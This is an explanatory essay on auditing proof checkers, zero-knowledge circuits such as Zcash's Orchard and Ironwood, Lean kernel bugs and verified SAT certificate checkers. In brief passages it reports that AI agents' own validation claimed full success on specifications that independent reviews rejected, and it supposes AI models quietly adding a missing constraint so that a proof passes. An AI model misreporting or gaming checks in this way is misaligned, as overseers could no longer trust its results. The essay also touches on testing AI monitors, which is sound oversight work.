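Picus, a tool for finding underconstrained circuits, automates this search. On large circuits, it can run out of time without determining whether the circuit is underconstrained. Wen and colleagues' tool, ZKAP, instead looks for suspicious patterns, such as a value that the code computes but no equation constrains. This takes less computation, but some of the patterns it flags are harmless. A third tool, zkFuzz, alters the program that computes the witness and checks whether the constraints still accept the result.

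An auditor of Orchard should have asked whether the scalar multiplication could give two different results for the same key and base point. It could, because the prover was free to use another base point in the middle stage. The auditor would have had to examine the scalar multiplication separately, since searching the whole payment circuit would have been much harder.

Searching for a conflicting pair of witnesses misses circuits that consistently give the same wrong answer, such as one in which a count of 13 violations wraps round to 0. Auditors also need to search the equations that the compiler produced, because the compiler can drop a constraint that is present in the source code.

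### Comparing independent checkers

Another approach is to give the same certificate to two checkers and accept it only if both do. If each checker accepts 1 percent of bad certificates and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 0.01 percent of them.

If a tenth of each checker's wrong passes come from flaws that both share, 0.1 percent of bad certificates get past both because of those flaws. Each checker also wrongly passes another 0.9 percent, and these errors coincide by chance on about 0.008 percent of bad certificates. The total is about 0.11 percent, or eleven times as high as before. A third checker with the same flaws would hardly help, because it would also accept that 0.1 percent.

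These numbers are only illustrative, and they describe accidental errors, not a certificate built to fool both checkers, like the false Collatz disproof.

The Lean Kernel Arena's results suggest that shared flaws are common. The nine kernels that accepted invalid proofs in late November accepted about three each, and six of the nine accepted the same invalid proof. If kernels made mistakes at random, this would almost never happen. Two pairs among the six have nearly the same name and are probably related, so there may be only four separate designs, but even four accepting the same proof is hard to explain by chance. Some cases are difficult, and programmers working separately tend to get them wrong in the same way.

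Developers can try to reduce this overlap. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel written from scratch that derives certain facts about each definition instead of relying on those stated in the exported file. It accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, although it gave no verdict on two.

Running more than one kernel also takes fairly little processor time. By the arena's estimate, Lean's official kernel needs about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, and the fastest kernel needs about one minute. But all the kernels check the same formal statement, so they can all accept a proof even if somebody wrote the wrong statement.

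### Proving the checker correct

When a search finds two conflicting witnesses, anyone can check them. When the solver behind the search reports that no such pair exists, there is nothing to look at. Philipp's checkers address this problem for several kinds of solver, including SAT solvers, which decide whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Here are four conditions that can't:

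1. $x$ or $y$
2. $x$ or not $y$
3. not $x$ or $y$
4. not $x$ or not $y$

A certificate in the LRAT format proves this in two steps. The first step adds the condition "$x$" and cites lines 1 and 2. If $x$ were false, line 1 would make $y$ true and line 2 would make it false. The second step cites the new condition along with lines 3 and 4. Since $x$ is true, line 3 makes $y$ true and line 4 makes it false, which is a contradiction. Each step lists the lines it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search for them and can be small enough to prove correct.

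Although the existing checkers were small, Philipp found soundness faults in three of them, partly by comparing their answers with those of the new verified checkers. One accepted a final step even when the cited lines led to no contradiction. Somebody had already reported this fault and proposed a fix, but it was still there. Another read numbers with a leading zero as octal, so it could mistake variable 10, written as 010, for variable 8 and find a contradiction that didn't exist. Philipp also found that four solvers reported "unsatisfiable" for conditions that could be met. One of them was z3, which many verification tools rely on.

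A fifth solver, Sundance, produced a valid proof about the wrong problem. Its input can include temporary assumptions that a later command removes, but Sundance ignored the command and kept them. It then proved that the enlarged set of conditions was contradictory, which was true, so a verified checker correctly accepted the proof. To catch this, a checker has to read the original input and confirm that the certificate is about that input. Solana and the six zkVMs needed the same kind of link between a proof and its claim.

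AI agents, nearly all running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs in Philipp's project. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the rest. For most certificate formats, the agents built two checkers. They proved the first correct in Isabelle and generated a program from it, then wrote the second in Rust and verified it with Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust programs. The Rust checker for LRAT certificates was as fast as the best unverified one on a single thread, so proving a checker correct doesn't have to make it slow.

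The proofs initially covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. Philipp swapped the commands for reporting success and failure. The program still passed Verus's checks, but it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The agents extended the proof to cover the choice of message, but the few lines that print it remain part of the trusted base.

The agents' own tests were also poor at revealing mistakes in specifications. A specification of how Verus translates programs into z3 queries failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' validation program reported complete success every time. In a later exercise with planted faults, the verified checkers rejected every false certificate, and all six gaps found were in the ordinary code and procedures around them.

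Philipp acknowledges that the reviews were less independent than they might seem, because all the agents used models from one family. A mistake typical of those models could have gone unnoticed by both the agent that wrote a specification and the agent that reviewed it. Using a different company's model for one of the two agents would probably help.

Verifying a kernel as complicated as Lean's is harder, partly because people have to get the mathematics right first. While working on lean4lean, Carneiro found an error in an earlier paper proof of several properties of Lean's logic, including that an expression can't have two genuinely different types. That property is only a conjecture in the 2024 paper on lean4lean, and the proof that the kernel is correct needs some version of it. The error doesn't undermine Carneiro's earlier argument that the logic is consistent, because that argument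 can be made without relying on the property.

Even when a checker's source code has been proved correct, its users still have to trust the compiler. The SAT proof checker cake_lpr avoids this by using a verified compiler, so its guarantee extends to the machine code. Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, extends the guarantee for its whole kernel in the same way. Philipp's LRAT checker is about eight times faster than cake_lpr but relies on the ordinary Rust compiler. A user who has time for the slower check could reasonably run both.

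### Checking keys, transcripts and totals

FoomCash's fault was in its verification key, so a correctness proof for the verifier's code would not have helped. Auditors therefore have to examine the deployed key. They can rebuild the key from the audited source code and the setup files, then compare the result with the deployed one. Philipp's agents check programs in a similar way, rebuilding them from a clean copy and comparing them bit for bit.

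If there was a trusted setup, the auditor can use its transcript to confirm that each contribution builds correctly on the previous one. Participants can confirm that the published hashes are theirs. For Groth16, even a quick check that gamma and delta differ would have caught the unfinished keys at Veil Cash and FoomCash.

A transcript can't show that any participant destroyed their secret number. It also can't show that the ceremony used the right formulas, as Sprout's case proved. To check the formulas, an auditor has to compare the published parameters with the ones that a security proof allows, but BCTV14 had no such proof.

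In case all of this fails, it helps to have a check that doesn't depend on the verifier. The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026) relays a developer's comparison of Orchard with Bitcoin, where a bug in 2010 let someone create 184 billion counterfeit coins. Bitcoin's transactions are public, so people noticed immediately and rolled the blockchain back. Zcash's turnstile also counts coins independently of the proofs, but it can only limit the damage from counterfeiting inside a pool.

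Such a safeguard needs its own tests. Zcashd's developers could have found the fault in its turnstile by deleting a pool's balance on a test node and then submitting a block that withdrew too much. Similarly, the operator of an AI monitor can regularly send it harmless test messages that should set off an alarm. These tests would reveal whether the monitor is switched off, but not whether it misses subtler kinds of misuse when it is working.

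### Rechecking old certificates

After developers repair a checker, they should rerun it on the certificates it accepted earlier, as the Lean Kernel Arena does with Mathlib.

Rechecking old proofs with the repaired verifier doesn't work for Orchard. The repair changed the verification key, so a proof made for the old circuit fails under the new key whether or not it was honest. Solana had the same problem, because adding the missing value to the hash changes the challenge, and the old proofs no longer match it. Investigators could still have separated honest payments from false ones if they had the witnesses, but the system is designed to keep those secret.

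Anyone who runs a checker should therefore decide in advance what to keep. For a formal proof, this means the exported proof, the statement and the library versions. For an AI grader, it means the answers and transcripts. Anthropic was able to search the 133 million exchanges that its filters had missed because it had such records. Publishing proofs also lets outsiders recheck them. StarkWare's *Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool* (2026) announced the release of all the Lean code for its proof about the pool's rules.

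### What the Ironwood proof establishes

Zcash's Ironwood pool combines several of these methods. According to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026), the pool opened on 28 July 2026 with a slightly modified version of the repaired Orchard circuit and the same Halo 2 proof system. It also has a turnstile and a machine-checked proof. Zcash co-founder Sean Bowe said the work had succeeded in "eliminating all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs" from Ironwood. Project Tachyon, one of the groups developing Zcash, said AI had cut this type of work from years to weeks.

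A proof about Ironwood's design alone would leave room for the same kind of mistake that affected Orchard. Orchard's design was right, but the Rust code that built its circuit had a mistake, and replaying the blockchain's history can't show whether anyone exploited it. CoinMarketCap's *ZEC Jumps 12% as Zcash Nears Proof Against Counterfeit Bugs* gives the project's reasoning that an undetectable counterfeiting bug must be in the specification, because people can detect a software bug later by replaying the history. This is true only if the specification includes the exact circuit in use.

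*Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, by the developer oxarbitrage, describes an independent project that proves theorems in Lean about a model of Orchard and Halo 2. One theorem is that the model's double-and-add method gives the correct scalar multiplication. This theorem would still be true if the deployed circuit let the prover choose the base point, because the model is separate from the Rust code.

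Another of the theorems is weaker than oxarbitrage's description of it as the formal proof that nobody can double-spend. It proves that if two notes have the same nullifier under the same nullifier key, they have the same commitment. It doesn't rule out the Orchard flaw, which let someone give one note several nullifiers by changing the key. The proof is valid, but the description would have misled a reader who relied on it.

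The project's list of assumptions is also incomplete. It includes the number of points on each curve and the security of several hash functions, but not Lean's compiler. At least two of the results depend on the compiler because they use `native_decide`, a command that runs compiled code and accepts the output.

zkSecurity's formalisation comes closer to the deployed circuit. During its one-week audit in June, zkSecurity (2026) modelled the whole circuit that checks an Orchard payment and proved it both sound and complete. The proof has no gaps marked `sorry` and adds only one axiom, which gives the number of points on the curve. The top-level statement is about the complete payment circuit, so the missing Orchard constraint would have made it unprovable if the model had reproduced the omission.

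But people copied the circuit into Lean by hand, with help from AI models, and nothing automatically compared the copy with the Rust code. The audit itself shows how this can go wrong. Zcash's Sinsemilla hash function should return a fixed point $Q$ for an empty message, but the library circuit also accepted $-Q$. The AI-written Lean version required every message to have at least one piece, which excluded the case that would have blocked the proof. This did no harm in Orchard, which never hashes an empty message, but someone relying on the Lean proof could have concluded that the library circuit was sound for every message.

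zkSecurity believes that its process would very probably have exposed any flaw affecting the complete circuit. That may be right, but it could be tested. The firm could give the process the old Orchard circuit, without telling the AI models about the flaw, and see whether the proof gets stuck. If the models quietly add the missing constraint, the proof will succeed even though the deployed circuit is unsound.

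After the audit, the firm began working with the Tachyon Foundation on a version that a program checks against the actual Halo 2 constraints, with a careful review of the specifications at each level. Bowe's claim depends heavily on that link to the actual constraints. According to Reservoir, SP1's Lean project already has such a link too, because it starts from the constraints that SP1 enforces.

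Even with a perfect link, the guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions. Halo 2 is sound only if certain problems on elliptic curves are too hard for an attacker to solve, and a large quantum computer could solve them. Ironwood's developers partly prepared for this by designing its notes so that owners may be able to recover them if quantum computers break the current cryptography.

The proof also depends on Lean, whose developers released a fix for the Collatz bug on the day Ironwood opened. The Block's report on the launch doesn't mention whether anyone reran the proofs with the corrected kernel. A proof written in good faith almost certainly wouldn't have used the bug, so there is little reason to suspect this one. But AI models helped to write it, and Lean's guide recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. The August fixes are a further reason to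 rerun it, preferably with nanoda and one of the verified kernels as well. This would take very little effort compared with the months of work behind the proof.

### Does the checking ever end?

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. They argue that a kernel needs a proof, that proof needs another kernel, and so on without end. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that people come to trust a theorem by reading, criticising and using its proof. They now argue that anyone who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the AI model that wrote it, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. Checking any of these takes more software, so "the infinite regress remains unbroken".

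Part of that list is wrong. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because the kernel checks the proof whatever its source. DeMillo and Lipton are also wrong to attribute nanoda's failure in the Collatz case to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, because the two had different bugs. They have a stronger case when they criticise the claim on Lean's home page that its small kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". The bugs of 2026 disproved that claim, and no further layer of checking could make it true.

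Another check is useful, even if it doesn't give absolute certainty, whenever the new checker is easier to trust than the thing it checks or is unlikely to have the same faults. For example, Lean's kernel checks the 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal's code, which leaves people to review the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that the proofs rest on.

When a chain of checks is circular, an auditor can add a checker that doesn't depend on that chain, as Philipp's project did. The project used Verus, which relies on z3, to verify Rust checkers that then helped to check z3's answers. This would prove little on its own, but a checker generated from Isabelle also accepted the certificates for all 3,726 answers, without using Verus or z3. The project still depends on Isabelle, but a fault would now have to go undetected by two quite different systems.

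Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of Verus the project uses. Each lets Verus approve a false statement about an ordinary program. Every certificate the project accepts must also pass a checker that doesn't run Verus, so these bugs alone can't get a false answer accepted.

DeMillo and Lipton's concern about scale is harder to answer. One false lemma in a widely used library could support thousands of false theorems, and people won't read most of what AI systems produce. Repairing the kernel and rechecking the library would remove such a lemma, but only after somebody had found the bug. Human review also depends on somebody finding the error. In DeMillo and Lipton's example, Euler proved a formula about solid shapes in the 1750s, and mathematicians took about a hundred years to work out which shapes it applied to.

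People therefore have to decide when another check is no longer worth its cost. Suppose accepting a particular bad certificate would cost $1 million. With the illustrative error rates from earlier, one checker leaves an expected loss of $10,000. A second reduces it to about $1,100, but a third with the same shared flaws saves only about $80 more. It then makes more sense to pay someone to read the specification, which none of the three checkers verifies.
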